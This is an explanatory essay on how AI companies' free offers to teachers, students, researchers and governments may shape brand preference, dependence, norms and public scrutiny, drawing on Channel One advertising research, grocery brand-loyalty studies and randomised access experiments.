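# How early free access by AI developers shapes public norms and dependence

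## What AI companies give to schools and universities

AI companies give schools and universities much of what they sell to everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic give American schoolteachers free versions of their chatbots, ChatGPT and Claude, and Google gives college students a free year of a paid plan for its chatbot, Gemini. The companies also run training courses, sign agreements with education ministries and take part in research. *Educational outreach* covers everything of this kind, including accounts, teacher training, curricula, grants, and agreements with universities or governments. *Early free access* is a narrower term for products, training or teaching material that people or institutions get free, or far below the usual price, before they have settled on a supplier.

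Corporate gifts to schools are much older than chatbots. Computer makers donated machines, broadcasters brought commercials into classrooms, and food companies and trade groups supplied *sponsored teaching materials*, meaning lesson plans, booklets, videos or courses that a company or trade group pays for and offers to schools. People have long argued over how such gifts affect which brands recipients prefer, what they go on using, what they can still do unaided, what they believe, and how freely they criticise the giver. With AI, the argument comes while many schools are still deciding which uses are acceptable and which supplier to rely on.

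### Offers to teachers

ChatGPT for Teachers is the older of the two large teacher programmes. OpenAI announced it in *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025), opening it to every verified educator at a US primary or secondary school, with unlimited messages, file uploads and a shared workspace that a district can manage. It was to be free through June 2027. OpenAI wrote that it might change the price after that, and that it would give notice so schools could decide whether to continue.

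OpenAI has since moved that date by a year. In *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026), published on August 26, OpenAI gave June 2028 as the end of the free period and announced partnerships with 55 more school systems in 20 states. It also said that its free access and training reached over 300,000 educators and staff in total. According to OpenAI's education newsletter, that is the number of people its 103 partner organisations employ, so the figure doesn't show how many have opened the product.

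Claude for Teachers followed in July 2026. Anthropic gives verified US school educators its premium features, a connection to the academic standards of all 50 states, and a library of "skills", which are ready-made instructions for tasks such as planning a lesson or adapting it to pupils at different levels. The package also includes agents, which are programs that work through a task on their own. A teacher can have Claude review the day's anonymised exit tickets (the short answers pupils hand in as they leave) at four every afternoon and adjust the next day's plan. *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026) reported that the company at first promised at least one free year. On November 13, Anthropic extended the free period to July 30, 2028.

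On August 28, Anthropic added a version for whole districts, again free for one year (*Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts*, 2026). That free period now ends on the same July 2028 date, according to Anthropic's *Set up Claude for Teachers for your school or district*. The two companies' free periods therefore end about a month apart. This looks like rivals matching terms, though Anthropic gives no reason in its note on the extension. The end dates also mean that no teacher in either programme has yet had to choose between paying and stopping.

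OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar data terms, but one difference in wording might matter. OpenAI does not train its models "by default" on what teachers share in the workspace, so someone may be able to change that setting. Anthropic states that it never trains on these conversations. Both companies offer protections designed around FERPA, the US federal law on student records. OpenAI has signed a standard privacy agreement for 16 states and a separate one for California, so districts there need not negotiate their own. Anthropic asks each district to accept one data agreement on behalf of all its staff. If the district later leaves, Anthropic returns its data on request and deletes its own copies within 30 days, except where the law requires it to keep them. Microsoft agreed to its terms with the teachers' unions. *Teachers unions announce AI safety agreement with Microsoft* (Merod, 2026)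 describes legally enforceable protections for student and teacher data, open to every US district from November 1, 2026.

Neither ChatGPT for Teachers nor Claude for Teachers gives accounts to pupils. Both companies also offer free courses in AI literacy and work with the American Federation of Teachers, a union whose AI training academy OpenAI supports. Anthropic has also joined with Teach For All, a network of teaching organisations, in a programme meant to reach more than 100,000 teachers and alumni in 63 countries. Participants learn to build classroom tools specifically with Claude, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Roll Outs Global AI Training Program for Teachers* (2026).

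### Offers to students and researchers

College students get free access for shorter periods than teachers do, and they are usually charged when it ends. *Start the semester with one year of Gemini, on us* (Shen, 2026) announced a free year of Google AI Pro for US students and of the smaller AI Plus plan for students in more than 140 other markets. Students must claim the offer by December 31, 2026, and Google's *Gemini for Students* still listed it in early December. They must provide a payment method when they sign up, and after the year Google charges $19.99 a month for Pro, or $4.99 or its local equivalent for Plus, unless they have cancelled. The Pro plan puts Gemini inside Gmail and Google Docs. It also includes five terabytes of storage, and students who have filled it will need to move files if they cancel.

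OpenAI's offer was shorter. Students got four free months of ChatGPT Plus, then paid $20 a month unless they cancelled, and they again had to provide a payment method up front. Claims closed on October 31, 2026, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Back to School offer for students*, so a new subscriber who signed up on the last day first pays at the end of February 2027. The offer was limited to US college students whose campus does not already provide ChatGPT Edu (OpenAI's education newsletter, *Issue 5*, 2026), the university edition that some institutions, such as the California State University system, buy in bulk. OpenAI sometimes gives ChatGPT Edu away as well, including to journalism students, some of whom will presumably go on to cover the company. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI offers 400+ ChatGPT Edu subscriptions to CUNY, Medill journalism programs*, reported that OpenAI gave more than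 400 subscriptions to graduate students and faculty at two journalism schools for the 2026–27 academic year.

OpenAI pledged $71 million in credits for Codex, its programming agent, to college students in Georgia, or $100 for each student, according to *OpenAI pledges $71 million for Georgia college students to use AI platform* (Armesto, 2026). The pledge was part of the company's commitment to communities around a $20 billion data centre it plans to build near Savannah. More than 100 local residents demonstrated against the project. It is unclear how much of the pledge was extra, since OpenAI has offered the same $100 to verified university students throughout the United States and Canada.

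In July 2026 OpenAI promised free access to 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers through a separate programme for academic researchers, and in November it raised the number to as many as 200,000. According to OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, each grant in the newest round covers the recipient and up to two collaborators, and the company does not train on their data by default.

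### Agreements with governments

OpenAI launched Education for Countries on January 21, 2026, with eight initial members: Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates, and the conference of Italian university rectors (OpenAI, 2026). Members get ChatGPT Edu, training and certificates for teachers and students, joint research on learning, and access to a network where governments share their experience. Teachers generally get access first. University students already have access, while secondary pupils start in small pilots.

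The programme grew quickly. Singapore joined in May, and that month OpenAI also announced a partnership to bring ChatGPT Edu and Codex to 50,000 students, teachers and researchers in Armenia. OpenAI (2026) reported that more than 84,000 educators in Kazakhstan had completed training and that 44,000 active educators sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, about 34 each.

OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't include a price, an end date or detailed data terms. OpenAI later promised "secure, compliant, and private" access, but that promise is hard to enforce. Some members may be paying close to the normal rate, which would make their agreements educational outreach but not early free access.

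### Why the companies give

The companies give three main reasons for offering free access, and each has some merit. The simplest is equal access. When OpenAI introduced its researcher programme in *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), it argued that the benefits of advanced AI should not stay with a few companies and rich laboratories. A free account helps a school with no software budget more than one that could have bought it anyway.

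OpenAI tells governments that AI in education prepares people for work. It describes a "capability overhang", the gap between what AI tools can do and what people do with them, and cites projections that nearly 40% of the core skills workers use today will change by 2030. It presents schools and universities as the place where a country closes this gap. OpenAI makes the same case to American colleges. It says that one in three college-aged adults uses ChatGPT regularly but few use it fully, so coursework should include AI tasks that resemble professional ones.

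Anthropic puts more emphasis on better teaching. It argues that decades of research support small-group instruction and lessons fitted to each pupil, but that teachers lack the time for them, especially in poor schools. The company concedes that early evidence on AI tools for students is mixed, and it bases its case on tools for teachers. OpenAI's reasoning has moved in a similar direction. Its *Closing the AI guidance gap in education* (November 2026) argues that more capable AI makes the role of teachers more important.

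Outside observers see commercial reasons for the same offers. The simplest is to increase usage. Engadget's *Google is offering college students a year of its AI Pro plan* calls the student deal a probable attempt to raise Gemini's usage numbers and predicts a press release about new subscribers some months later. Automatic renewal fits that interpretation, since some students will keep paying because they like the plan and others because they forgot to cancel. Another reason is to gain goodwill. The Georgia credits may well help students, but they also gave OpenAI something to offer in a state where residents were protesting against its data centre.

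A reviewer at the analysis site Serious Insights argued that Education for Countries gives OpenAI a part in the evidence, skills training and public discussion that define good AI-enabled education, so a government might come to mistake one supplier's product plans for a national strategy. The reviewer added that Microsoft and Apple had some experience of this with personal computers. OpenAI also gains knowledge from schools, and openly acknowledges that feedback from partner districts shapes the product.

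The two sets of reasons are compatible and sometimes the same. By closing the overhang, OpenAI means getting a population from occasional to everyday use of AI, which is also how a company builds a market. A company can sincerely hold both reasons. Whether a gift is cynical or generous also doesn't determine whether it leaves a school better off or unable to manage without it.

### Six possible effects

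Free access might change which brand people prefer, whether they keep using the product, what they can do without it, how hard it is for their institution to stop using it, what they believe about AI, and how willing they are to criticise the company. One of these changes can easily happen without the others, so they are better treated separately than as a single process in which a company gets people young and keeps them.

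*Brand preference* is a tendency to choose one brand over another when price and availability are equal. A teacher may prefer Claude and still stop using it in August 2028 because her school will not pay for it. Continued use does not require brand preference. A student who forgets to cancel Google's plan is a paying customer from the thirteenth month, whether or not he prefers Gemini.

Switching costs give institutions a further reason to stay with a supplier. A *switching cost* is the money, time or lost work involved in changing supplier, and *lock-in* occurs when switching costs keep a customer with a supplier it would otherwise leave. Anthropic's instructions to districts contain a small example. When a district brings its staff into one organisation, teachers who already have accounts on its email domain get 30 days to respond. Some of their material cannot move, and if a teacher does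 nothing, Anthropic closes the account and deletes its data. Moving to a competitor would probably involve higher switching costs than this move between Claude accounts, although Anthropic's promise to return a departing district's data should reduce them.

*Dependence* means being worse off when access ends than if one had never had it. It can affect a person's skills, as when a student never learns to plan an essay because ChatGPT always does it, or an institution's operations, as when a school cuts teachers' planning time because AI is saving them hours. Heavy use alone is not dependence. An experienced teacher who drafts every worksheet with AI, but could go back to writing them herself next week, would lose only convenience if access ended.

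Beliefs about AI can spread among people who don't use it. A *norm* is a shared sense of what most people do or what is acceptable. A teacher who has never used a chatbot can still come to feel that refusing to use one is eccentric. *Public scrutiny* is the critical examination of AI companies by citizens, teachers, unions, researchers, the press and lawmakers, and the demands that result. Scrutiny can also change separately. A union officer might keep the same opinions after a company's grant but voice them less in public. A physicist with a free account might find more faults to write about.

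### What different kinds of evidence can show

Suppose a school asks its 40 teachers in August whether AI belongs in the classroom, then offers them all a free AI account in September. Twenty accept. In August, 15 of these users and six of the 20 non-users agreed that it does. In June, after a year of free access, 16 users and six non-users agree. Someone who saw only the June results, 80% against 30%, might conclude that free access had won the users over, but 45 of those 50 percentage points were there before it began. That earlier gap is a *selection effect*, a difference between groups that existed before the exposure and that people can mistake for its result.

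Much of the evidence the companies publish comes from single surveys of people who use their products, which cannot show how the products affected them. At the first of OpenAI's AI Skills Jams, hands-on workshops in the summer of 2026, 93% of participants said they left with something they could use again, and 96% planned to apply what they had learned within 30 days. The participants were educators who had come to an AI workshop during their summer break, and they were reporting intentions. In Slovakia, more than nine in ten educators in an early university survey said they were more productive, and in Kazakhstan, nine in ten of those surveyed found ChatGPT Edu useful for work. Surveys are well suited to finding out what people think, and repeated surveys of a well-drawn sample can track how a norm changes.

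Random assignment deals with selection directly, because if chance decides who gets access, the groups start out alike on average, and a later difference larger than luck would produce comes from the access. OpenAI came close to running such an experiment unintentionally. When its researcher programme received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, it decided to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery among eligible applicants. Comparing winners with losers a year later could show whether free access changed which tools researchers pay for, or how they write about OpenAI. The test would be imperfect, because losers can buy ChatGPT themselves or get in through a later round. The November round would not work as a test, because OpenAI is awarding those 50,000 grants to whoever applies first, and the quickest applicants are likely to be the keenest.

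When access isn't assigned at random, researchers look for a *natural experiment*, in which a circumstance outside the recipients' control determines who is exposed. OpenAI's privacy agreement might provide one. It covers Illinois but not neighbouring Indiana, so an Illinois district can adopt ChatGPT for Teachers with less paperwork than a similar district in Indiana. If adoption is sharply higher just inside Illinois, a later difference in what the schools buy might be due to the free product. The comparison assumes that nothing else relevant changes at the border, but states also differ in school funding and AI policy.

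OpenAI is working with the University of Tartu, Stanford and Estonia's AI Leap foundation to study learning, thinking and long-term skills in more than 20,000 students, and it has committed to publishing the findings. Following the same students over time is better than asking users whether they are satisfied, but the programme is nationwide, so there are few students without access to compare them with. Anthropic plans to pilot an evaluation of teachers' wellbeing and practice in Detroit's public schools. As the companies describe them, neither study would measure brand preference, lock-in or willingness to criticise.

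Internal documents can show what a company intended or expected. A memo that set a target for turning free student accounts into paid ones would be much better evidence of Google's motives than Engadget's guess from the published terms, but it would not show that the students went on to pay. Marketing departments can misjudge their influence on customers, and they have some reason to exaggerate it to the people who approve their budgets.

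## Advertising in classrooms and lasting brand preferences

In 1989 Whittle Communications, an American media company, began offering schools free video equipment if they showed its daily television programme, Channel One. Each 12-minute programme contained ten minutes of news and two of advertising, for pupils in grades 6 to 12, aged roughly 11 to 18. Some schools accepted and others refused, so researchers could compare pupils who saw the commercials in class with pupils who did not. Few other gifts to schools have let researchers measure an effect on brand preference.

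### The Channel One bargain

Schools signed up for Channel One for three years. According to Consumer Reports' *Captive Kids*, whose publisher campaigned against Channel One, each school promised to show the programme on 90% of school days and in 80% of its classrooms. The company installed a satellite dish, two central video recorders and a 19-inch television for every classroom. Schools could use the equipment for other purposes, but Channel One owned it and took it back if a school dropped the contract. Advertisers such as Snickers, Pepsi and Reebok paid $194,000 for 30 seconds of airtime. By the company's count, which opponents disputed, the programme reached 350,000 classrooms in about 12,000 schools.

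The schools gave up 12 minutes of class time a day in exchange for the equipment. Gloria Blackwell, president of California's Parent Teachers Association, calculated that this added up to six full school days a year, including one full day of commercials. She argued that the advertising time alone cost taxpayers more than the equipment was worth. Many principals accepted the deal anyway. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that one in California got 104 networked screens that his school could not normally have afforded, and that the head of a Catholic school in Chicago called the commercials "one of the tradeoffs".

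Channel One was most common in schools with many poor pupils, according to a University of Massachusetts study described by Celano and Neuman (1994). Critics thought this was because these schools had the greatest need for televisions. The pattern creates a selection effect. Pupils in poor and rich districts may buy different snacks and shoes even before they see a classroom commercial, so comparing all Channel One schools with all other schools would be misleading.

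A commercial may work better in a classroom than at home because pupils can't change the channel or leave the room, and they may not see a competing brand's commercial afterwards. A teacher has also asked them to watch, which can look like approval. Pupils in one later study had mistaken ideas about their school's role in producing Channel One.

Free AI accounts differ from Channel One in two ways. OpenAI and Anthropic don't require teachers to use their chatbots on 90% of school days, as Channel One did with its broadcasts. A free AI account is also the product the company hopes to sell, whereas Channel One showed students ads for other companies' products. The Channel One studies are therefore evidence about repeated exposure to ads with a school's apparent approval, but they don't measure the effects of using a product for a year.

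### What viewers wanted and what they bought

Bradley Greenberg and J. Brand surveyed students at two pairs of Michigan high schools. One school in each pair showed Channel One and the other did not. They matched the schools on income, racial composition, test scores, spending per pupil, population density and student-teacher ratio. The sample included 373 students in the Channel One schools and 454 in the others. They described the results in *Channel One* (1993), an article for the educators' association ASCD.

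Greenberg and Brand logged four weeks of commercials for 16 products and picked the five that appeared most often: a brand of chips, a drink, a brand of sneakers and two candies. Students used a seven-point scale to rate how strongly they agreed that, for instance, these chips were the best available. The viewers' average rating was higher for all five.

A question that names a brand may remind viewers of its commercial, so the researchers also listed eight types of product, such as gum, mints and sneakers, and asked which brand the student would most likely buy. Viewers named advertised brands more often, by 9 percentage points for sneakers and for mints and by 4 points on average. This was the survey's closest measure of brand preference, although some students may have been thinking of price.

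Finally, the students marked which of 12 advertised products they had "recently" bought. Viewers and non-viewers did not differ.

Brand and Greenberg (1994), in *Commercials in the classroom*, measured the same three things separately: what students thought of the products, what they intended to buy and what they had bought. They also asked about conversations with friends and parents. They concluded that the commercials produced positive feelings towards the products and increased students' intentions to buy them, but they did not list actual purchases among the effects. The samples again numbered 373 and 454, with average ages of 15.5 and 15.8, so both articles almost certainly use the same survey, and the second adds detail to the first rather than replicating it.

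Students may want a product more without buying it more because many 15-year-olds don't do the family shopping. The survey could also have missed a small difference in purchases. If about half of each group buys a product, chance alone will often produce a gap of 4 points between groups of this size. The finding does make a large effect on purchases unlikely.

I find the absence of any survey from before the programme arrived a more serious problem.

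With only four schools, a shop near one of them that happened to stock the advertised mints could account for a 9-point gap. Greenberg and Brand also measured materialism, using five questions with a total score from 5 to 35. Viewers averaged 17.3 and non-viewers 16, but Greenberg and Brand acknowledge that this difference may have existed before Channel One. They called it a very strong statistical difference, but it is small. One question asked students how far they agreed that they usually wanted what they saw in commercials. Viewers averaged 3.0 out of 7 and non-viewers 2.8, so both groups leaned towards disagreeing.

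Better evidence about the effects of Channel One's advertising might exist if Whittle had wanted it. The company paid for a major three-year study of the programme, but according to Greenberg and Brand the researchers were not permitted to examine the advertising. A later review, *Channel One and the Education of American Youths*, found the commercials' negative effects harder to assess than the programme's other effects because so few people had studied them. OpenAI's announced plans for research in Estonia also leave out brand preference, though nothing suggests that OpenAI has forbidden researchers to study it. Still, a company that pays for research has little reason to ask whether its gift is working as marketing.

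### A lesson about advertising

*Benefits and costs of Channel One in a middle school setting* (Austin, Chen and colleagues, 2006) tested whether lessons in media literacy, the skill of judging the aims of news and advertising, could change how pupils respond to Channel One. The participants were 240 seventh- and eighth-graders at a school in Pullman, Washington, who all watched the programme. One group had no lesson, a second had a factual lesson, and a third had the same lesson in a more emotional style. The researchers assigned the groups at random and questioned the pupils only afterwards.

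The random assignment was weaker than the number of pupils suggests. *Channel One and Effectiveness of Media Literacy* (Austin, Pinkleton and colleagues, 2006), which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the researchers assigned 15 whole classes and mixed them where they could. That left about five classes in each group, so one unusually keen class could noticeably shift a result.

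Press coverage concentrated on what pupils remembered. *Attention to Ads Seen in Channel One Study* (Tonn, 2006) reported that pupils remembered an average of 3.5 advertisements and 2.7 news stories per week. But they had also seen more advertisements than stories. They remembered 11% of the advertisements and 13% of the stories, which implies that a week's programmes contained about 32 advertisements and 21 stories. Pupils were therefore almost as likely to remember an advertisement as a news story, even though the advertisements lasted about 20 seconds and the stories more than two minutes.

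Pupils who had either version of the lesson became more sceptical of advertisers and remembered more of the news. The university's own account, WSU News' *WSU health researchers consider TVs in classrooms*, suggests that these pupils also recalled more advertisements. Bruce Pinkleton, one of the researchers, warned against expecting such training to remove the effects of advertising entirely.

The experiment can't show whether the lesson reduced buying, because pupils reported their purchases over the previous three months, and most of that period presumably came before the lesson. They reported buying an average of 2.5 advertised products. Pupils who liked Channel One also learned more from it and tended to want more of what it advertised. A school that chose the programme for its news could therefore find that the most attentive pupils were also the most receptive to the advertising.

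OpenAI and Anthropic offer courses in AI literacy alongside their products. Austin's results give some reason to think that a lesson can make pupils warier of a company trying to reach them, but university researchers rather than Channel One designed that lesson, so a supplier's own course may not have this effect.

### "These children weren't in an isolation box"

Judy Harris, Channel One's chief executive, made that remark in reply to the 2006 study. She questioned whether the channel's commercials alone had led pupils to buy the products, since pupils also saw advertising elsewhere and were influenced by their friends.

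This objection is valid for the figure of 2.5 purchases, because every pupil in the experiment watched Channel One and there was no comparison group. Pupils at a school without the programme might have bought just as many Snickers bars and fast-food meals.

Her reply doesn't affect the lesson's results. All three groups lived in the same town and presumably saw similar advertising at home. Random assignment should have spread any remaining differences roughly evenly among them. If pupils who had the lesson were more sceptical afterwards, the lesson is the most likely reason.

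Harris's reply only partly answers the Michigan survey. The non-viewers had televisions at home too, and if both groups saw similar advertising outside school, the classroom commercials account for the 4-point difference in intentions. The reply works only if outside influences differed between the schools. They might have, because schools matched on income and test scores can still differ in how much television their students watch and which shops are nearby.

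Channel One's defenders also made a version of this argument, saying that two more minutes of advertising did little harm to children who already saw so much. The Michigan results fit this fairly well, since the effect on intentions was modest and there was no apparent effect on purchases. The $194,000 that advertisers paid suggests they expected a larger effect, but it doesn't show that the ads had one.

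### How long a preference can last

Greenberg and Brand measured preferences while the students were still watching. Research on advertising gives little reason to think such preferences would last long after graduation. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2010) review the literature and report that studies that detect any effect usually find it fades within weeks, or at most five or six months. But their own study found that years of living with a brand can leave a preference that lasts for decades.

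Bronnenberg and colleagues began with the fact that Americans in different places buy different brands of the same groceries. In their slides, Folgers' share of the coffee market ranged from 16% in some places to 59% in others, and Maxwell House's from 4% to 46%. Local residents might prefer the brand they have always bought, or the leading brand might be cheaper and easier to find there. People who move between states help separate these explanations, because they see the same products, prices and advertisements as their new neighbours but have different past experience with the brands.

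The researchers used records from 38,098 American households that scanned the barcodes of their groceries between October 2006 and October 2008. A survey supplied each shopper's state of birth, current state and age on leaving the first. In each of 238 categories, such as canned soup or bar soap, the researchers took the two best-selling brands and calculated how often a household chose the leader. They then placed each migrant on a scale:

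relative share = (migrant's share − birth state's share) ÷ (current state's share − birth state's share)

Each state's share comes from people who never left it. A migrant scores 0 if she still buys like the people in her birth state and 1 if she buys like her new neighbours.

Recent migrants scored about 0.6, meaning that roughly 60% of the gap closed as soon as they moved. Half of the remaining 40% took about 25 years to close, and even after 50 years migrants still differed measurably from lifelong residents.

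Suppose a coffee brand has 50% of the market in the state where a woman grew up and 70% in the state she moves to. Before the move, she buys the brand half the time. Soon afterwards, she buys it 62% of the time, which closes 12 points of the 20-point gap. The remaining 8 points are purchases that still go to a rival brand because of her past. After about 25 years, when she is middle-aged, she buys the brand 66% of the time, so 4 points of the gap remain.

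This reasoning would fail if people who move already have unusual tastes. For example, people who like the coffee sold in the West might be more likely to move there. The data included 226 households that moved during or shortly before the recorded period, and the researchers could check what many of them bought before moving. Those who moved in the final year had an average score of 0.09 before the move, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so they had been buying much like everyone else in their birth states.

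A second check used 52 pairs of brands introduced in 1955 or later. Migrants' state of birth did not predict their choice between brands that did not exist when they left, as it should have if migrants simply had different tastes. Together, the two checks are good evidence that experience caused the lasting difference, although the first depends on a small number of households.

People who moved after the age of 25 showed a similar jump and went on adjusting, so the results don't support the idea that childhood fixes brand preferences for life. Older movers adjusted more slowly, which Bronnenberg and colleagues attribute to the greater experience they had accumulated before moving.

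### What a free year might leave behind

The researchers express this idea in a simple model. A shopper's chance of choosing a brand is a weighted average of two things:

chance of choosing the brand = 0.62 × its present appeal + 0.38 × its share of her past purchases

Present appeal is the chance that someone with no past purchases would choose the brand, given its price, quality, advertising and availability. Recent purchases count slightly more than old ones. A purchase loses 2.6% of its remaining weight each year, so it takes about 26 years to lose half.

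A temporary offer has little lasting effect on experienced shoppers in this model. Bronnenberg and colleagues consider two equally popular brands, one of which cuts its price by about 15% for a year. Its share rises from 50% to 56.2%, then falls back to 50.1% when the old price returns, leaving only 1.6% of the initial gain. This suggests that a company would win little lasting loyalty from such shoppers with one free year.

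A year with only one brand has a larger effect on people with no past purchases. Suppose a student's only experience of chatbots is a free year of Gemini, after which a rival is equally good, equally cheap and equally easy to get. Without that year, she would choose Gemini half the time. Using the grocery estimates, the model predicts that she will choose it 69% of the time in the following year, 63% in the second and 60% in the third. By comparison, a shopper with 50 years of evenly divided purchases who spends one year buying only one brand then chooses it about 51% of the time.

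Early free access could therefore matter much more than an ordinary discount, provided that it reaches people before they have used a competitor. Google's free year probably isn't early for many American students, because they already use ChatGPT. A teacher who had avoided chatbots until her district offered Claude is closer to the student in the example.

The model also suggests that a late competitor can catch up by discounting. If one brand has the market to itself for five years, a second brand needs a discount of about 15% for a little over a decade to reach an equal share. A discount of more than 30% shortens this to two years.

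### Why groceries may be a poor guide to AI

The grocery estimates come from unusually stable markets. To infer what migrants had experienced, Bronnenberg and colleagues had to assume that a brand's present share in a state was a good guide to its earlier share. They tested this assumption in 27 categories with surveys from 1948 to 1968 and found it approximately true. Individual brands had risen and fallen, but present shares predicted shares from around half a century earlier, with no strong overall drift. Nobody could make a similar assumption about chatbots, because ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022, and its makers and their competitors have replaced their leading models every few months since.

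A can of soup also stays much the same from one year to the next. When competing products are nearly identical, habit can decide which one people choose. But even in the grocery model, a large difference in quality can outweigh habit. Suppose the student has used Gemini for a year, and a rival she has never tried releases a much better AI model, one that 90% of people new to both would choose. The grocery model predicts that she would choose the rival 56% of the time straight away. Real users might switch faster or slower, since nobody has estimated the two weights for AI.

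Other differences suggest stronger brand preferences for AI than for groceries. Past experience influenced brand choice more in grocery categories with heavy advertising, and in categories such as beer and soda that people consume together from branded packages. AI companies also advertise heavily, and a teacher who projects a chatbot onto the classroom wall shows the whole class which brand she uses. Unlike groceries, software also stores its user's work, but that adds to switching costs rather than to brand preference.

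A chatbot user can try a competitor in minutes, often for free, and can use both on the same afternoon. Shoppers can try another coffee just as easily, and many evidently don't. But unlike chatbot users, they have little reason to expect that the alternative has improved recently.

The grocery study therefore makes it plausible that early free access has a lasting effect, especially on people who have never used a competing product. But it doesn't provide a number that should be applied to AI. Researchers could make a better start with a modest version of the Michigan survey, asking students, without naming brands, which chatbot they would choose if all were free, and asking them again two years after their free access ends. The lottery for OpenAI's researcher programme would provide a comparison group.

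### Google's slides on loyalty

Google employees were considering the long-term value of young users before Gemini existed. On January 20, 2026, a court filing made public parts of a November 2020 presentation called "Business Case for Kids and Families at Google". The presentation is an exhibit in a lawsuit by school districts, families and state attorneys general, who accuse Google and other companies of building addictive products that harm young people. Tech Oversight Project's *Unsealed Court Documents Show Teen Addiction Was Big Tech's "Top Priority"* (2026) quotes the presentation's claim that bringing children into Google's ecosystem "leads to brand trust and loyalty over their lifetime".

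*Chromebooks train schoolkids to be loyal customers, internal Google document suggests* (Roth, 2026) reported that the presentation included a study in which the laptop brands used in schools influenced later purchases. The presentation also described YouTube in schools as a possible "pipeline of future users". In an internal comment, someone summed up the case as "not just schools" but also a cool product that "keeps a kid/teen for life".

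Some of the most quotable material came from outside Google. A line about getting people onto an operating system early and keeping their loyalty "potentially for life" comes from a 2017 *New York Times* story, which the presentation quoted several times. Some of the harsher wording comes from the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group that wants Congress to regulate these companies. Its *YouTube* (2026) calls schools "customer acquisition funnels", a phrase that does not appear in the passages it quotes from Google. The presentation is heavily redacted, and the missing parts might make the plan look better or worse.

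Google's spokesperson, Jack Malon, told Roth that the documents mischaracterise the company's work. He said YouTube does not market directly to schools and was responding to strong demand from educators. He added that administrators control how their schools use it and that pupils under 18 need a parent's consent. This may all be true, but it is about YouTube and does not explain why a presentation on children and families treated lifetime loyalty to Google as a business benefit.

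The slides are good evidence that some people at Google saw early access as a way to gain loyal customers and argued this to colleagues. They don't show that the company's leaders adopted the argument, or that it was the main reason for any particular offer to schools. They are even weaker evidence about Google's free year of Gemini for college students, which came almost six years later and in a different market.

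The quoted slides also do not show that the strategy worked. They contain no comparison between what pupils bought as adults and what similar pupils from schools without Google products bought. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram and another company in the same lawsuit, did look at its users' behavior. According to the Tech Oversight Project, a 2018 internal Meta report found that people who joined young stayed longer. But people who join a social network at 13 may differ from those who join at 30, and they may stay because their friends are there.

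"Over their lifetime" is also a stronger claim than the grocery study supports. Most of the gap between a shopper's brand purchases and those typical of her new state closed as soon as she moved, though Bronnenberg and colleagues could still detect her old state's influence 50 years later.

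## Whether people keep using what they first got for free

When a student's free year of Gemini runs out, she can cancel, choose to pay, or do nothing and be charged automatically. The grocery study suggests that her year of use will have some effect on what she does, but the shoppers in that study paid for their coffee throughout. A few experiments have followed people after a free period ended.

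### Four routes from a free period to later use

The student may have learned what Gemini can do. If it was better than she expected, she will want to keep it even when she has to choose again. If it disappointed her, she will leave as soon as it costs money. A free year should barely change what a student does next if she already knew Gemini well.

Habit forms through use. Someone who uses Gemini gets used to the way it answers and stops considering other ways of doing the same job. Whether she keeps using it should then depend on how often she has used it, and an account she never opened should have no effect.

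A student may also keep her Gemini subscription through inattention. She means to cancel, or would if she thought about it, but never does. A reminder distinguishes inattention from learning and habit, because a student who likes Gemini or has grown used to it will keep it after reading one.

Fourth, free access may make people less willing to pay later. Someone who has paid nothing for a year may come to see zero as the fair price, an effect economists call *anchoring*. She could use Gemini every day and still refuse to pay $19.99 a month, a price she might have accepted if she had never had it for free. If anchoring is strong, former free users should be less likely to subscribe than similar people who never got the offer.

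### Having access and using it

People may not use a free account they are given. For *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Chen and Yang (2018) recruited about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities in November 2015. They set aside the 331 who already used software to get around China's internet censorship. They gave two-thirds of the others, chosen at random, 18 free months of a tool that normally cost $25 a month. The tool gave access to Google, YouTube and the foreign newspapers that the government blocks.

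Only 55% of the students who got just the tool for bypassing censorship ever activated it, even though setup took less than a minute and the researchers sent repeated reminders. Ignored messages alone don't explain this, because when Chen and Yang raffled 100 free accounts for Youku, a Chinese video service, 86% of the winners activated them within a week. Students who regularly used the tool spent 79 minutes a day on foreign websites, about half of that on Google, YouTube, Facebook and Twitter. Fewer than 5% of them regularly read foreign news.

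Another randomly chosen group of students got the tool and four months of encouragement to read the foreign press. For the first two months, they received newsletters describing the blocked sites and did not respond. They then received four quizzes, each of which paid $2.50 for an answer they could find within a couple of minutes on the front page of the *New York Times* Chinese edition. Those who had activated the tool began reading the site for 5.6 minutes a week, over 40% of the 12.9 minutes averaged by the newspaper's paying subscribers in the United States.

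The quizzes ended in March 2016, but the reading continued until the experiment finished in April 2017. Chen and Yang then offered the tool at a discounted $4.50 a month for at least three months. About 23% of the encouraged students paid, compared with fewer than 1% of the students who had never had the tool. Students who were given only access renewed significantly less often than the encouraged group, although nearly 21% of them intended to keep their access, presumably for Google and entertainment.

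The encouraged students' beliefs changed too. They trusted foreign news more and domestic news less, and they rated their trust in China's central government 1.58 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. On average, they answered 0.9 more questions correctly on a seven-question quiz about recent censored events. But some of their beliefs became less accurate. They became too pessimistic about the Shanghai stock market, and their forecasts of American growth moved further from the truth.

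Chen and Yang acknowledge that their design cannot separate learning from habit as the reason the students kept reading. The students came to expect more information from foreign newspapers than they had at first, which points to learning. They also read for longer when there was more to find out. In the week of the Panama Papers, a leak of files on offshore companies, their reading time rose by 157%. But the proportion who visited regularly changed much less from week to week, which looks more like habit.

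In Kenya, by contrast, giving people access to a product was nearly enough to get them to use it. Dupas (2014), in *Short-Run Subsidies and Long-Run Adoption of New Health Products*, gave 1,120 rural households vouchers for a new type of antimalarial bed net at randomly chosen prices from $0 to $3.80. Almost 98% of the households offered a free net collected it, and about 90% had a net in use a year later. People who had paid nothing were as likely to use their nets as people who had paid.

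The most likely reason for the difference is that the Kenyan households already wanted bed nets, since four in five owned at least one. The Beijing students also took up what they already wanted, such as Youku and YouTube, and ignored the newspapers until somebody gave them a reason to look at them.

### Paying after paying nothing

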